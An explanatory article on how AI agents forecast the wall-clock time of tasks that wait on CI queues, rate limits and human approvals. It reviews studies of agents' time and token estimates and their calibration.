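# How AI agents should estimate wall-clock time when their tasks wait on external queues

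## What does a time estimate for an agent's task have to include?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. When a person asks an agent how long a task will take, the useful answer is the wall-clock time, which is the time between handing over the task and getting the result. It includes the agent's own work and the time spent waiting for machines, services and people that have other demands on them. An agent that leaves out those waits can be wrong by hours even if it estimates its own working time accurately.

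A software developer asks a coding agent at 10:00 to fix a bug (the times here are illustrative). After six minutes the agent hits a rate limit, a cap on how many requests or tokens a user may send to a service in a given period. Four minutes later the service accepts requests again, and the agent finishes the fix in another two. It submits the change to the project's continuous integration (CI) pipeline, which automatically builds and tests code changes before the project accepts them. All the test machines are busy, so the change waits nine minutes for one, and the tests then run for 14. One test fails. The agent corrects the mistake in three minutes, and the second attempt spends two minutes in the queue and 14 in testing. At 10:54 the agent asks one of the developer's colleagues to approve the change. The colleague is in meetings until 13:30, then reads the change for ten minutes and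 approves it.

The developer gets the result after three hours and 40 minutes, of which the agent worked for 11 minutes. If the agent had answered "about ten minutes" at 10:00, that would have been close to its working time, but the developer would have expected the result three and a half hours too early.

### The parts of the total

Wall-clock time includes working time, when the agent is generating text or running its own tools, and waiting time, when it can't continue until it receives permission or something outside it finishes. An external queue is any shared resource or person the agent must wait its turn for, such as test machines or a busy colleague.

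A wait can have two components, which behave differently. Queueing delay is the time before the job's turn comes. In the example it is 171 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the colleague's meetings to end. Service time is how long the job takes once its turn has come, here 28 minutes of testing and 10 of reading. A rate limit adds only queueing delay.

Failures add repeated passes. If a task goes through *N* passes, and pass *k* needs working time *W*, queueing delay *Q* and service time *S*, the total is

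$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (W_k + Q_k + S_k)$$

In the example, the first pass took 8 + 13 + 14 = 35 minutes and the second took 3 + 158 + 24 = 185. Adding up the steps of a plan tends to underestimate the time, partly because nobody knows *N* at the start and the plan usually includes only one pass. The sum is also correct only if everything happens in sequence. If the agent updates the documentation while the tests run, the overlapping minutes count once, as working time.

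Working time consists of calls to the language model and tool use. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) models the time for a call as φ + *o*/*v* seconds, where φ is a fixed delay before the first token (a token is a word or piece of a word), *o* is the number of tokens in the output and *v* is the number generated per second. Each tool adds its latency multiplied by the number of times the agent uses it. At two seconds to the first token and 50 tokens per second, a 400-token call takes ten seconds, and 60 such calls take ten minutes.

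The formula treats φ and *v* as constants, but they vary in a busy data centre. Requests to the model also wait in a queue, which *JS$^2$* (2026), a proposal for serving agents faster, identifies as the main delay inside model calls when many requests arrive together. Users can't easily separate this delay from the agent's work, so it is simplest to count it as working time. Working times recorded on a quiet night are therefore a poor guide to those on a busy afternoon. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that latency depends on both the task and the system that serves it, and that the same application can spend most of its time in the model on one installation and in the tools on another.

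### What the agent controls, observes and infers

The agent has most control over its working time, because it can choose a smaller fix or stop checking sooner. It also has some influence over the waits. Running the tests locally before submitting makes a second pass less likely. If the agent had asked for approval at 10:12, while the change was still waiting for a test machine, the request might have reached the colleague before the meetings began. The agent cannot change how many other jobs are ahead of it or how fast a person reads.

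An agent can't control some other quantities, but it can observe them if it has the right tool and uses it. It can check whether a test job has started, and it can often look up how earlier jobs went. GitHub, for example, reports average run times, average queue times and failure rates for Actions, its CI service. These correspond closely to service time, queueing delay and the chance of another pass. But an average queue time doesn't show how long the wait can be on a bad day.

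The agent can only infer the rest from history, such as whether the tests will fail, how busy the machines will be in an hour, and when the colleague will look at the request. At 10:00, nearly the whole forecast depends on these inferences. By 10:54, the agent has observed two trips through the pipeline and only the approval is still uncertain, which is a good reason to give the developer a new estimate then.

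### Why one number is a poor answer

Usually, most waits are short and a few are very long. *SPORK* (2026), which proposes a way to speed agents up, reports that the median tool call in web browsing took 1.19 seconds, while one call in 20 took more than 70 seconds (the 95th percentile).

Waits for people can be even more skewed. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) logged how long 43 developers left coding agents idle before typing the next message. These gaps include reading, thinking and time away from the desk, so they are not approval times. The median gap was 1.4 minutes and the mean was 46.7 minutes, yet 90% of gaps were shorter than 20.6 minutes, less than half the mean. A forecaster who has to give one number must choose between the median, which half the waits exceed, some by many hours, and the mean, which is close to hardly any actual wait.

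A single-number estimate can be a time when the task has almost no chance of finishing. For example, a change that is ready at 17:00 may be approved within 20 minutes or the next morning. The average of those outcomes can be in the middle of the night, when nobody is approving changes.

A better answer is a quantile forecast, which gives a time and the probability that the task will finish by then. For the bug fix, an agent might answer that there is a 50% chance of a result by 11:30 and a 90% chance by noon tomorrow. The developer can see from the gap between those times that something in the process is unpredictable. The agent can also name the cause, in this case the approval.

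Such forecasts are only useful if they are calibrated, meaning that 90% forecasts are met nine times in ten. Calibration has to be judged over many forecasts. One late result is little evidence against a 90% forecast, because one in ten should be late. Forecasts also need to differ between tasks. An agent that gave every task the same 90% time, taken from the history of all its tasks, could be well calibrated, but its forecasts wouldn't help distinguish a quick job from a slow one.

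### What an agent knows about time

A language model needs a harness, the software that runs its tool calls and keeps the session. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes the harness as a scaffold that manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow. Anthropic says of its own product that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Codex is the harness for OpenAI's models. The distinction matters for time estimates because most of the information an agent can get about time reaches the model through the harness.

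*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) defines an agent as the model inside its harness and notes that the model has no internal clock. The model has to work out the time from its context, which includes the transcript (the running record of messages, tool calls and results). The paper's list of time cues in transcripts and a similar list in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) cover most of the table below. The entries on outside systems follow from the definition of an external queue.

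| Information | Where the agent gets it | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How long people take over such tasks | Training data | Describes people, not the agent |
| Current date and time | The prompt or a clock tool | Out of date as soon as work continues |
| Duration of finished tool calls | Tool output, such as a test report | May cover only part of the delay |
| Times of earlier events | File dates, logs, code history | Two readings are needed for an interval |
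| Amount of text generated | The transcript | Converts to time only at a known speed |
| Its own generation speed | Not available during generation | Varies with hardware and load |
| Time elapsed during generation | Not available during generation | Needs a clock reading before and after |
| Load on outside systems | A status tool, if there is one | Shows the present, not the next hour |
| When a person will respond | History, or asking the person | Often unknown to the person too |

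*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) converts text to time by multiplying the number of tokens by the seconds per token. This works for the model's own output if the speed is steady and known. Speed depends partly on where the model runs. In Garikaparthi's illustration, the same 200 tokens of code might take four seconds on a data-centre processor, eight through a remote service and 20 on consumer hardware. Some providers also sell one model at several speeds.

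The conversion fails altogether for waiting time. Wang and colleagues distinguish an active state, in which the model reads and generates, from a standby state between messages, in which it computes nothing. The length of the next message does not indicate how long standby lasted. A user may think for an hour and type five words, or paste ten pages in a second. If the colleague replies with the single word "approved", a transcript without timestamps looks the same whether the reply came at 10:55 or 13:40.

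The "Wall time" that Codex attaches to a command's output covers only the running of the command, according to *TraceLab*, the public trace page of SyFI, the University of Washington group behind the developer logs. The full interval, from the model issuing the call to the result coming back, can also include waiting for a person's permission, starting the shell and scheduling. An agent that learns from the reported figure will leave the time spent waiting out of its estimates.

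Most gaps in an agent's knowledge of the past are easy to fill. Claude Code and Codex both let the model call a clock, and the difference between two readings is the elapsed time, however fast the model generates text. But the agent has to take those readings. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), four of five models usually called a clock when the prompt left out the date, and the fifth almost never did. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) describes a related failure, in which agents decide whether to call a tool without considering how much time has passed since the last message. After a three-hour wait, such an agent could rely on an outdated test result.

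A clock is much less useful for forecasting, because it cannot show how many steps the task will need or how long the queue will be. Agents tend to overestimate even their own working time. To forecast, an agent needs records of comparable tasks and waits. A harness can store these records, but a model does not accumulate them simply by running.

### Who uses the estimate, and what errors cost

The most obvious user of the estimate is the developer who handed over the task. If the estimate is too short, the developer sits waiting or promises a customer the fix sooner than the agent can deliver it. If it is too long, the developer may do the job by hand, or start something else and leave the finished result unused for hours.

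Manager agents, which divide a job among other agents, need time estimates to decide whether a slow specialist is worth the wait and which branches to run in parallel. Underestimating the wait holds up every step that depends on the result, while overestimating it may lead a manager to needlessly pick a faster but worse method or start a duplicate. Garikaparthi points out that these errors compound when managers call other managers.

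Schedulers, the programs that allocate computing capacity, also have to estimate how long an agent's session will wait. Chang and colleagues found production sessions idle for minutes to hours between steps, still holding memory and disk space. If a scheduler predicts a short wait, it keeps the session loaded, which wastes that space when an approval takes all afternoon. If it predicts a long wait, it moves the session to cheaper storage and has to load it back even if the approval arrives in a minute.

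Agents themselves use time estimates when they poll, or repeatedly check whether an outside process has finished. Claude Code can check a build or a code change at intervals. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the user doesn't set the interval, the agent picks a delay between one minute and one hour, shorter when a build is finishing and longer when nothing is pending. Checking too early wastes tokens, and checking too late adds idle time to the total. A notification from the CI pipeline avoids this trade-off, but a user planning the afternoon still needs an estimate.

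The best time to plan by depends on how bad lateness is for the user compared with unneeded slack. If each minute of lateness is three times as bad as each minute of slack, the user should plan by the 75% quantile, the time that the task has a three-in-four chance of meeting. If slack is worse, the user should plan by a time below the median. An agent rarely knows which is worse for its user, so it should report two or three quantiles instead of choosing one for the user.

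## How well do agents forecast their own working time?

Researchers have tested agents' forecasts of working time more directly than their forecasts of any other part of the total. Current agents usually overestimate how long they will work, and a typical forecast is off by a factor of about three. They are better at judging how long a finished task took, as long as the transcript still contains clock readings. When asked to forecast tokens instead of minutes, however, agents tend to underestimate.

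### Forecasts for 222 tasks

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran the broadest test of forecasts in minutes, using 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. The tasks range from exam questions and slide editing to software repairs and AI research projects. The researchers tested Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, all at maximum reasoning effort.

In one session, the agent read the task and estimated how many minutes it would need. In another, it did the task with no time limit and no instruction about how long to work, while a timer outside its container measured the run. Separate sessions matter because an agent that has just estimated 90 minutes may work towards that figure.

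The main score is the deviation factor, which divides the larger of the forecast and the runtime by the smaller. An exact forecast scores 1. For a 10-minute task, forecasts of 5 minutes and 20 minutes both score 2. The typical deviation in the table is the geometric mean of these factors, which gives huge misses less weight than an ordinary average would. The bias is the geometric mean of forecast divided by runtime, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

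| Agent | Median runtime | Forecasts that were too high | Typical deviation | Bias | Slope (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 13 min | 63% | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.89 (0.78–0.99) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 min | 66% | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.12 (0.97–1.29) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 min | 83% | 3.8 | about 3 | 0.89 (0.78–1.01) |

The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents. Sol had the largest errors mainly because it finished sooner than the others while giving similar forecasts.

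The slope in the last column comes from a straight line that the researchers fitted to the logarithms of the forecasts $\hat{T}$ and the runtimes $T$:

$$\log \hat{T} = \alpha + \beta \log T + \varepsilon$$

Here ε is the scatter around the line. Without it, the equation is the same as $\hat{T} = e^{\alpha} T^{\beta}$. If the slope β is 1, forecasts are a constant multiple of the runtime, though they may all be too high or too low. If β is 0, the agent gives the same forecast for every task. When a task takes ten times as long, its forecast is about 8 times as long at a slope of 0.89 and about 13 times as long at 1.12.

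Forecasts can have a slope near 1 and still be inaccurate. An agent that always forecast three times the true runtime would have a slope of exactly 1, and its user could correct every forecast by dividing by three. Scatter is harder to correct because no single adjustment removes it.

Assuming that the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, a rough estimate from the summary figures is that dividing Sol's forecasts by three would reduce its typical deviation from 3.8 to about 2.6. This assumption roughly reproduces the shares of high forecasts in the table. The same kind of correction would hardly help the other two agents, reducing Fable's deviation from 2.6 to about 2.5 and Astra's from 2.9 to about 2.8. Under the same assumption, when Fable forecasts 15 minutes, the runtime has a 90% chance of falling between a little under two minutes and nearly 80 minutes.

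Some of this scatter is unavoidable, because an agent can take different routes through the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models each attempted 500 coding problems four times. On average, the highest token count of the four attempts was about twice the lowest. If runtimes vary by a similar amount, chance alone would produce a typical deviation of about a factor of 1.3, so most of the error in Fable's forecasts must have other causes.

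Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured each unrestricted runtime only once per agent and task, so they could not estimate how much it varies between runs. They also tested only three agents, from two companies. The direction of the bias could differ for other models, or for the same models at lower reasoning effort.

### The same guess for every task

The same researchers had earlier tested Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex on ProgramBench and found that their forecasts barely changed with the task. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from scratch with only the compiled program and its documentation, and no internet access. Each agent had to print its estimate as the first line of output and then do the work.

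Both models guessed around an hour and a half for most tasks. The slopes were 0.24 and 0.19, so a task that took ten times as long got a forecast less than twice as long. Opus 4.8 still looked well calibrated because its runs happened to average 85 minutes, close to its average forecast of 99 minutes. Almost two thirds of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the runtime. GPT-5.5's forecasts averaged 72 minutes but its runs averaged 17.5, and only 1% of its forecasts were within the same factor. When Opus 4.8 finished in under 25 minutes, its forecasts were as far off as GPT-5.5's on the same tasks.

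The slopes on the 222 tasks are close to 1, but the mix of tasks changed along with the models, so the slopes don't show that newer models have learned to tell long tasks from short ones. The larger suite includes exam questions that take a minute or two and research projects that take hours, and an agent needs little self-knowledge to rank those. ProgramBench tasks, by contrast, all have the same form. A developer who only hands over bug fixes needs forecasts that distinguish one bug fix from another, and a slope across 18 benchmarks doesn't measure whether agents can do that.

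More information about the task did not make either model's forecasts consistently more accurate in a second ProgramBench study. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol either the task prompt alone, the prompt and the documentation, or both plus a sandbox and tools for examining the program. Sol's forecasts grew longer with each addition, but Sol tended to stop after about half an hour almost regardless of the task. That pattern would have been visible in a log of its previous runs, but not in the program itself.

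### Human time and agent time

Models may forecast high because they have read a great deal about how long people take and little about how long agents take. If they were only repeating human times, their forecasts should be the same no matter whose time the prompt asks about. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this in 4,100 fresh sessions with Fable 5 and Sol, asking how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional".

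Fable's forecasts for a human were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Small changes in wording moved the forecasts by about 10% or less, so wording doesn't explain these differences. Both models also forecast slightly shorter times for themselves than for other frontier agents. In the most extreme case, Fable forecast that rebuilding LuaJIT, a programming-language implementation, would take it eight hours and a human 4,000 hours.

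The models therefore make some allowance for their own speed. Neither forecast any advantage over a person on short tasks, but both forecast being roughly ten times faster on the longest ones. This fits other preliminary results for the same two models, whose forecasts were furthest above the true runtime on short tasks and closer to it on long ones. An agent that forecasts a person's working time for a two-minute job will overestimate, even if it allows for its own speed on a two-day job.

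This is still indirect evidence about the cause. The wording test shows that the models' answers depend on who does the work, but it doesn't show how the models arrive at either answer.

### Judging a run that has finished

Estimating how long a finished task took should be easier than forecasting it, because the run has left a record. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the three agents how long they had spent on 23 of the tasks, and removed evidence about time in stages.

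| Condition | What the agent could use |
|---|---|
| Oracle | The finished session, its usual tools and a tool that reports elapsed time |
| Native | The finished session and its usual tools |
| Context-only | The finished session, with all tools switched off |
| Replay | A transcript rebuilt from the log, with no tools |
| Scrubbed | A rebuilt transcript without timestamps and other explicit time cues, and no tools |

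Each agent gave two answers per task and condition. The answers were almost exact with the elapsed-time tool and nearly as good in the Native condition, and they changed little when the agents lost their tools or their harness. Sol's typical deviation, for example, was 1.07. In the Scrubbed condition, Sol's deviation rose fivefold to 5.38. Astra's rose 2.5-fold and Fable's 1.9-fold, both to about 2.6. Fable had been less accurate to begin with.

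Without the cues, Astra declined to give a number in its first reply in 29 of 46 cases, which may have been more honest than giving one. The researchers then asked again for a best estimate.

Ten of the 23 tasks were difficult science questions, which leave short transcripts with few events. These tasks accounted for most of the error for Sol and Astra. On the other 13 tasks, the Scrubbed deviations were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. A long transcript of commands and results evidently contains a good deal of information about duration even without clock readings, though the exact figures are uncertain with only 13 tasks.

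Counting the visible events in a transcript may indicate how long a run took about as well as asking the agent. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, the number of visible events had a correlation with runtime (on a log scale) of 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. The agents' own reports had correlations of 0.86 and 0.48. There's little reason to ask an agent how long it took if the harness can record the start and end of each run.

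An agent can accurately recall how long it worked, or keep to a set time, and still forecast poorly. With time cues, Sol recalled its working time to within a few per cent, yet its forecasts had the largest errors of the three. Astra is typically off by a factor of 1.18 when a user asks it to work for a set time, but by a factor of 2.9 when it forecasts how long it will need.

### The earlier evidence from short tasks

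Before AgentTime, the main evidence was Garikaparthi's study of four models on 68 tasks, such as writing a function, summarising a document or composing a haiku. Most tasks needed only one reply and took between one and 90 seconds. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o and two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, all now well behind the best available.

In the first of four experiments, the models forecast how many seconds each task would take them. The median forecast was 6.1 times the true duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. The means were 7.0 and 4.4, and the study's summary figure is an overestimate of four to seven times. That figure leaves out the open models, whose median forecasts were too low, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the true duration. Their forecasts had no reliable relationship with how long the tasks took.

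Garikaparthi repeated the tasks at four levels of reasoning effort, and the results suggest why the overestimates were so large. GPT-5's median forecast was 7.8 times too long at minimal effort and 3.8 times too long at high effort. The model generated more text at high effort, which brought the true duration closer to its forecasts. Qwen3-8B's underestimates grew when its thinking mode was on, because it took longer and did not allow for the extra time.

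This makes it hard to tell how much forecasting has improved since. The bias of 1.3 to 3 on the 222 newer tasks is much smaller than GPT-5's, but those agents ran at maximum effort on jobs that typically took several minutes. A model that estimated time the same way as before would also look better under those conditions.

In his second experiment, Garikaparthi asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. On random pairs they were almost always right, because the durations often differed by a factor of two to four. He then chose 26 harder pairs. Five had nearly identical durations, ten matched different types of task with similar durations, and 11 were "counter-intuitive", meaning that the task labelled harder finished sooner. The models got between 46% and 58% of these pairs right, about the same as guessing.

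GPT-5 chose correctly on only two of the 11 counter-intuitive pairs. Garikaparthi takes this as a sign that GPT-5 judges duration by how difficult a task looks. A model guessing at random would get two or fewer right about 3% of the time, but if four models guessed, at least one would do so about one time in eight. The other three models scored close to half. Several of the differences were also too small to matter for planning, such as 8.3 seconds against 8.4. The models did well on random pairs, a result that is more relevant to scheduling.

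Other research gives some support to the idea that models judge by apparent difficulty. Bai and colleagues compared the number of tokens agents used on coding problems with experts' estimates of how long a developer would need. The two rankings were only modestly correlated. About 7% of the problems that experts estimated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem estimated at over an hour. An agent that forecasts its own effort from how hard a problem looks to people will therefore often be wrong.

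In the third experiment, models estimated how long they had just taken, without any timing information. GPT-4o's estimate was 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5's was 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. The agents in AgentTime also did badly under these conditions.

The fourth experiment gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six tasks that required several steps and tools, such as building a web page or debugging a project. GPT-5 finished each in 41 to 75 seconds, and its forecasts were about 6 to 26 times too long. GPT-4o's forecasts were too high for three tasks and too low for the other three.

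Four of GPT-4o's six runs failed, each after 609 to 616 seconds. Durations this close together suggest that a ten-minute limit ended the runs. If so, the recorded durations are censored, meaning they are only lower bounds on how long the agent would have continued. GPT-4o's low forecasts would then have been even further from the truth, and the forecast of about 20 minutes that counts as too high might not have been. Six tasks are also far too few for a general conclusion about agents.

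### Why forecasts of tokens are too low

Studies of token use find the opposite bias. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could estimate what they still needed to finish a task. The tasks were Sokoban box-pushing puzzles, questions that require several searches, software bugs from SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse business.

The researchers first had a model do the task while they logged the resources it used at each turn. They then replayed the record to the same model up to a given turn, added a summary of its use so far, and asked it for a range for its remaining use. The model could also answer "impossible" if it no longer expected to finish within its budget. Because the rest of the run was already on record, the researchers could compare each range with the actual use. Asking during the run would have used tokens and so changed the quantity the model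 had to estimate.

When a predicted range missed the true value, it was more often too low than too high. This held for all 20 combinations of model and environment, and at every stage of the run. On successful SWE-bench runs, the ranges contained the true value between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

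The contrast with forecasts in minutes could have several causes, but the main one can't be that Lin and colleagues asked mainly about the remaining budget while the time studies asked about the whole task. In a pilot on Sokoban and the search questions, Lin and colleagues asked for the total at the start of the task, and the answers were again too low more often than too high. Bai and colleagues also asked for totals before work began, after letting the agent inspect the code, and all eight of their models tended to underestimate. The two teams share three members, so their results are not fully independent.

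Differences between models don't explain the conflict either, because GPT-5 overestimated its working time in Garikaparthi's study, including on all six multi-step tasks, and underestimated its token use in Bai and colleagues' study.

The budget in the prompt may have exaggerated the bias in BAGEN. For a Sokoban puzzle, the prompt set a limit of 2,500 tokens and instructed the model to give a range only if it expected to stay within that limit. A model that followed this instruction could not give a range above the remaining budget, so if the run went over budget, the range could only be too low. The SWE-bench budgets were medians for each group of runs, so this could have affected up to about half of the runs there. However, Bai and colleagues describe a method with no such limit, and their models still underestimated.

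Part of the answer is that tokens accumulate in a way that time does not. An agent sends its whole transcript back to the model at every call. If the transcript starts with *L* tokens and each of *n* calls adds *g* more, the total input is

$$nL + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 in each of 50 calls reads about 1.7 million tokens in total. If it counted each token only once, it would forecast about 60,000, when the actual total is almost 30 times that. Working time grows much more slowly than the token total because the provider can store and reuse its processing of text the model has already read. At ten seconds per call, the 50 calls take a little over eight minutes, so if the same agent forecast 15 minutes, its estimate would be nearly double the actual time.

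This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that the underestimates were worst for input tokens. It can't be the whole explanation, because their models also underestimated output tokens, which the agent generates only once. Lin and colleagues' token counts for SWE-bench likewise excluded text reused from earlier turns. An agent that calculated its time from its expected output would underestimate both tokens and minutes, unless it also assumed that it generates text very slowly. More likely, the forecast in minutes doesn't come from a token count.

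Models may forecast by starting from familiar figures and adjusting too little, which would make their forecasts too high in minutes and too low in tokens. Most task durations in their training data are for humans, who take longer than agents. Most familiar token counts come from chat, and Bai and colleagues found that coding tasks used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical multi-turn conversation. None of these studies tests this explanation directly. A good test would ask the same agent to forecast both its time and its token use before each run.

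Until someone does that, we can't assume that an agent's token forecast, converted into minutes, has the same bias as a direct forecast of minutes.

### Forecast ranges that are too narrow

AgentTime asked agents for a single number of minutes, so it doesn't show whether they know how uncertain their forecasts are. The closest evidence is again about tokens. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) asked agents for the 5th and 95th percentiles of their token use, which should contain 90% of outcomes between them, and compared these ranges with repeated runs of the same tasks.

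The ranges the agents gave before starting contained only 52.7% of outcomes. After completing some of their calls, the agents gave ranges for the remaining tokens, and these contained 77%. Ranges from a statistical model trained on earlier runs contained 82% at the start, but they were more than twice as wide on average.

The agents' central forecasts compared much better with the trained model's than their ranges did. On SWE-bench problems, GPT-5.4's forecasts at the start of a task were off by an average of 152,000 tokens, against 144,000 for the trained model. But the ranges matter more to users who plan around a 90% time. If agents are as overconfident about minutes as they are about tokens, the real chance of meeting a deadline is probably much lower than the 95% an agent claims. No test of ranges in minutes is available.

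### The comparison with people

People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a bias psychologists call the planning fallacy. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a 1994 paper on this bias by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, and point out that their own agents tend to overestimate instead. The familiar advice to add a safety margin to any estimate would therefore make most of these forecasts of working time worse.

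People are often late because of interruptions, other commitments or colleagues who take longer than expected. The agents in these tests had one task and nothing to interrupt them, which limits the comparison with people. Their forecasts were too high, but this doesn't show that agents would avoid the planning fallacy when those causes of delay are present.

### Delays that the tests leave out

As Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe them, none of the 18 benchmarks in AgentTime makes an agent queue behind other users for test machines or wait for a person's approval. Each run had its own new container on a rented machine, and any graphics processor supplied was dedicated to that run. The researchers removed the benchmarks' time limits, and the agent alone decided when it had finished. Where tasks involve other people, as in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, those people are simulated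 and have no other commitments to delay their replies.

The agents did share one resource with other users, the model service. They reached it through subscriptions, direct connections and OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to model providers. The measured runtime includes any time spent queueing for the service, which may explain some of the scatter.

The other studies are no closer to a real queue. Garikaparthi's multi-step tasks needed only a terminal, Python and a text editor. The coding agents that Bai and colleagues tested worked without human intervention. The warehouse in Lin and colleagues' study does include waiting, since goods take weeks to manufacture and ship, but the weeks are simulated and always pass two at a time. The delivery times also don't depend on how many other customers have placed orders, so the simulation leaves out what makes a shared queue hard to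 predict.

Overestimating the work doesn't make up for such delays. The median forecast in AgentTime was 15 minutes. For the bug fix described earlier, that would have been 1.4 times the working time, but the wall-clock time was almost 15 times the forecast.

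## How well do agents judge how long an outside process will take?

Agents can learn from experience how long an outside process takes if it is short and takes about the same time on each run. Researchers have hardly tested whether agents can forecast the wait in a congested queue. Most studies of waiting give the agent a way to wait and record when it checks or acts, but don't ask it for a forecast, so its expectations can only be inferred from its behaviour. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations, one of which counts delays in conversation turns instead of seconds.

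### Learning a regular delay

*Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing forecasts directly. The researchers told each agent that it had just run a command on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that share the work of running software. They simulated the commands and drew each completion time at random, with a mean of 35 seconds for updating a program, 45 for restarting a service and 55 for adding copies of a database. The agent could sleep for as long as it chose or check the status, and each check returned only "pending" or "done".

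The researchers scored each round with a regret formula, in which lower is better:

$$R = n\,e^{d/t}$$

Here *R* is the regret, *n* is the number of checks, *t* is how long the job took and *d* is how long after the job ended the agent found out. A single check at exactly the right moment gives a regret of 1. On a 45-second job, a single check after 60 seconds gives 1.4, while two checks give at least 2. One late check therefore beats two checks if it is less than 69% too late, which on this job means before 76 seconds. The prompt also encouraged caution by warning that an early check would cause "serious accidents".

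Before each round, the agent saw which commands it had run earlier, how long it had slept and how many checks it had needed. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long sleeps and shortened them over the 12 rounds. GPT-5.1 slept for about the right time from the start and changed little. Qwen3-Next, a smaller open model, slept for 60 seconds every time and scored competitively with the others. All four models are about a year old.

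The shortening is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because the prompt told the agent to begin with a conservative guess and then cut the last successful sleep by 10–20%. An agent could follow that rule without any idea of how long cluster commands take. She and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied the strategy, and suggest that models could learn the delays themselves through training.

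The feedback also left out the true completion time. If the first check after 60 seconds found the job done, the agent knew only that it had taken 60 seconds or less. A longer trial with another model, Kimi K2, shows how this can mislead. Over 21 rounds, the model cut its sleeps for the restart command from 90 seconds to 45, as the rule required. It then reasoned that the system had probably become more efficient, although the simulated delays had not changed and it had chosen the shorter sleeps itself. Its next choice was 40 seconds, when a job with a mean completion time of 45 seconds had about a two-in-three chance of still running.

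Kimi K2's first guesses also give little support to the researchers' hypothesis that models can estimate from a command roughly how long it will take. It guessed 60 seconds for adding database copies, 90 for the restart and 120 for the update, but in the simulation the update was the fastest on average and adding copies the slowest. Those averages were the researchers' own assumptions, though, so the model might have been right on a real cluster.

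### Why a fixed sleep did nearly as well

She and her colleagues drew the delays from a gamma distribution with shape 20, which describes the total time of 20 consecutive, independent stages with the same average length. Long and short stages tend to cancel out, so the standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{20}$ of the mean, or 22%. A restart that takes 45 seconds on average finishes within 63 seconds 95% of the time.

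Because these times vary so little, a constant estimate can work well. If we ignore the limits the researchers placed on extreme values, a 60-second sleep would be long enough for nearly all updates, nine in ten restarts and two thirds of the commands that add database copies. The 95th percentile in this simulation is 1.4 times the median, compared with almost 60 times for the web-browsing tool calls in *SPORK*. An agent that slept until the 95th percentile would lose 14 to 22 seconds on average in the simulation, depending on the command. In web browsing, it would usually sleep for over a minute on a call that took about a second.

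The simulated delays also vary much less than waits in a real queue, and they don't depend on the time of day or on other people's jobs. This test therefore can't show whether an agent allows for how busy a queue is.

### Knowing whether a result is there and still current

While it waits, an agent has to remember that a result is still missing. After a long wait, it also has to decide whether older results are still valid.

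*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* tests the second ability with TicToc, a dataset of 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. Every conversation has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. The threshold for a long gap depends on the scenario, because share prices go out of date within seconds and published regulations hardly change.

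At least five people judged each of the 5,592 versions, and the researchers kept the 3,016 with clear judgements. An agent's score is the average of two percentages: how often it called the tool when people thought it should, and how often it answered directly when people preferred that. An agent that always or never calls the tool scores 50%.

Without timestamps, the models scored close to 50%. With a timestamp on every message, none exceeded 65%. Instructions in the prompt did little for most models, while further training on part of the dataset helped more. Calculating the difference between two timestamps is easy, so the harder part is probably judging how quickly the information goes out of date. This judgment is a kind of forecast about an outside process, although the test compares it with people's preferences, not with what really changed.

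*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do while they wait for a result. It gave 19 models two or three tasks at once, such as buying shares and organising files, and let them make one tool call per turn. Each call first returned a notice that the function was still running, and in the main test the result followed one turn later. A good agent would switch to another task in the meantime. A run succeeded only if the agent completed every task.

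The best model, GPT-4.1, succeeded in 38% of runs. The table compares these runs with runs in which tools responded immediately, to isolate the effect of the delay. It combines the published results for two and three tasks.

| Model | Immediate replies | Delayed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 40% | 31% |
| GLM-4-9B | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 5% |

A one-turn delay more than halved the success rate of three of the four models. A second turn of delay reduced GPT-4.1's success rate from 38% to 26%, but Qwen-Max's rose from 26% to 31%. All four models are old, and newer ones may cope much better.

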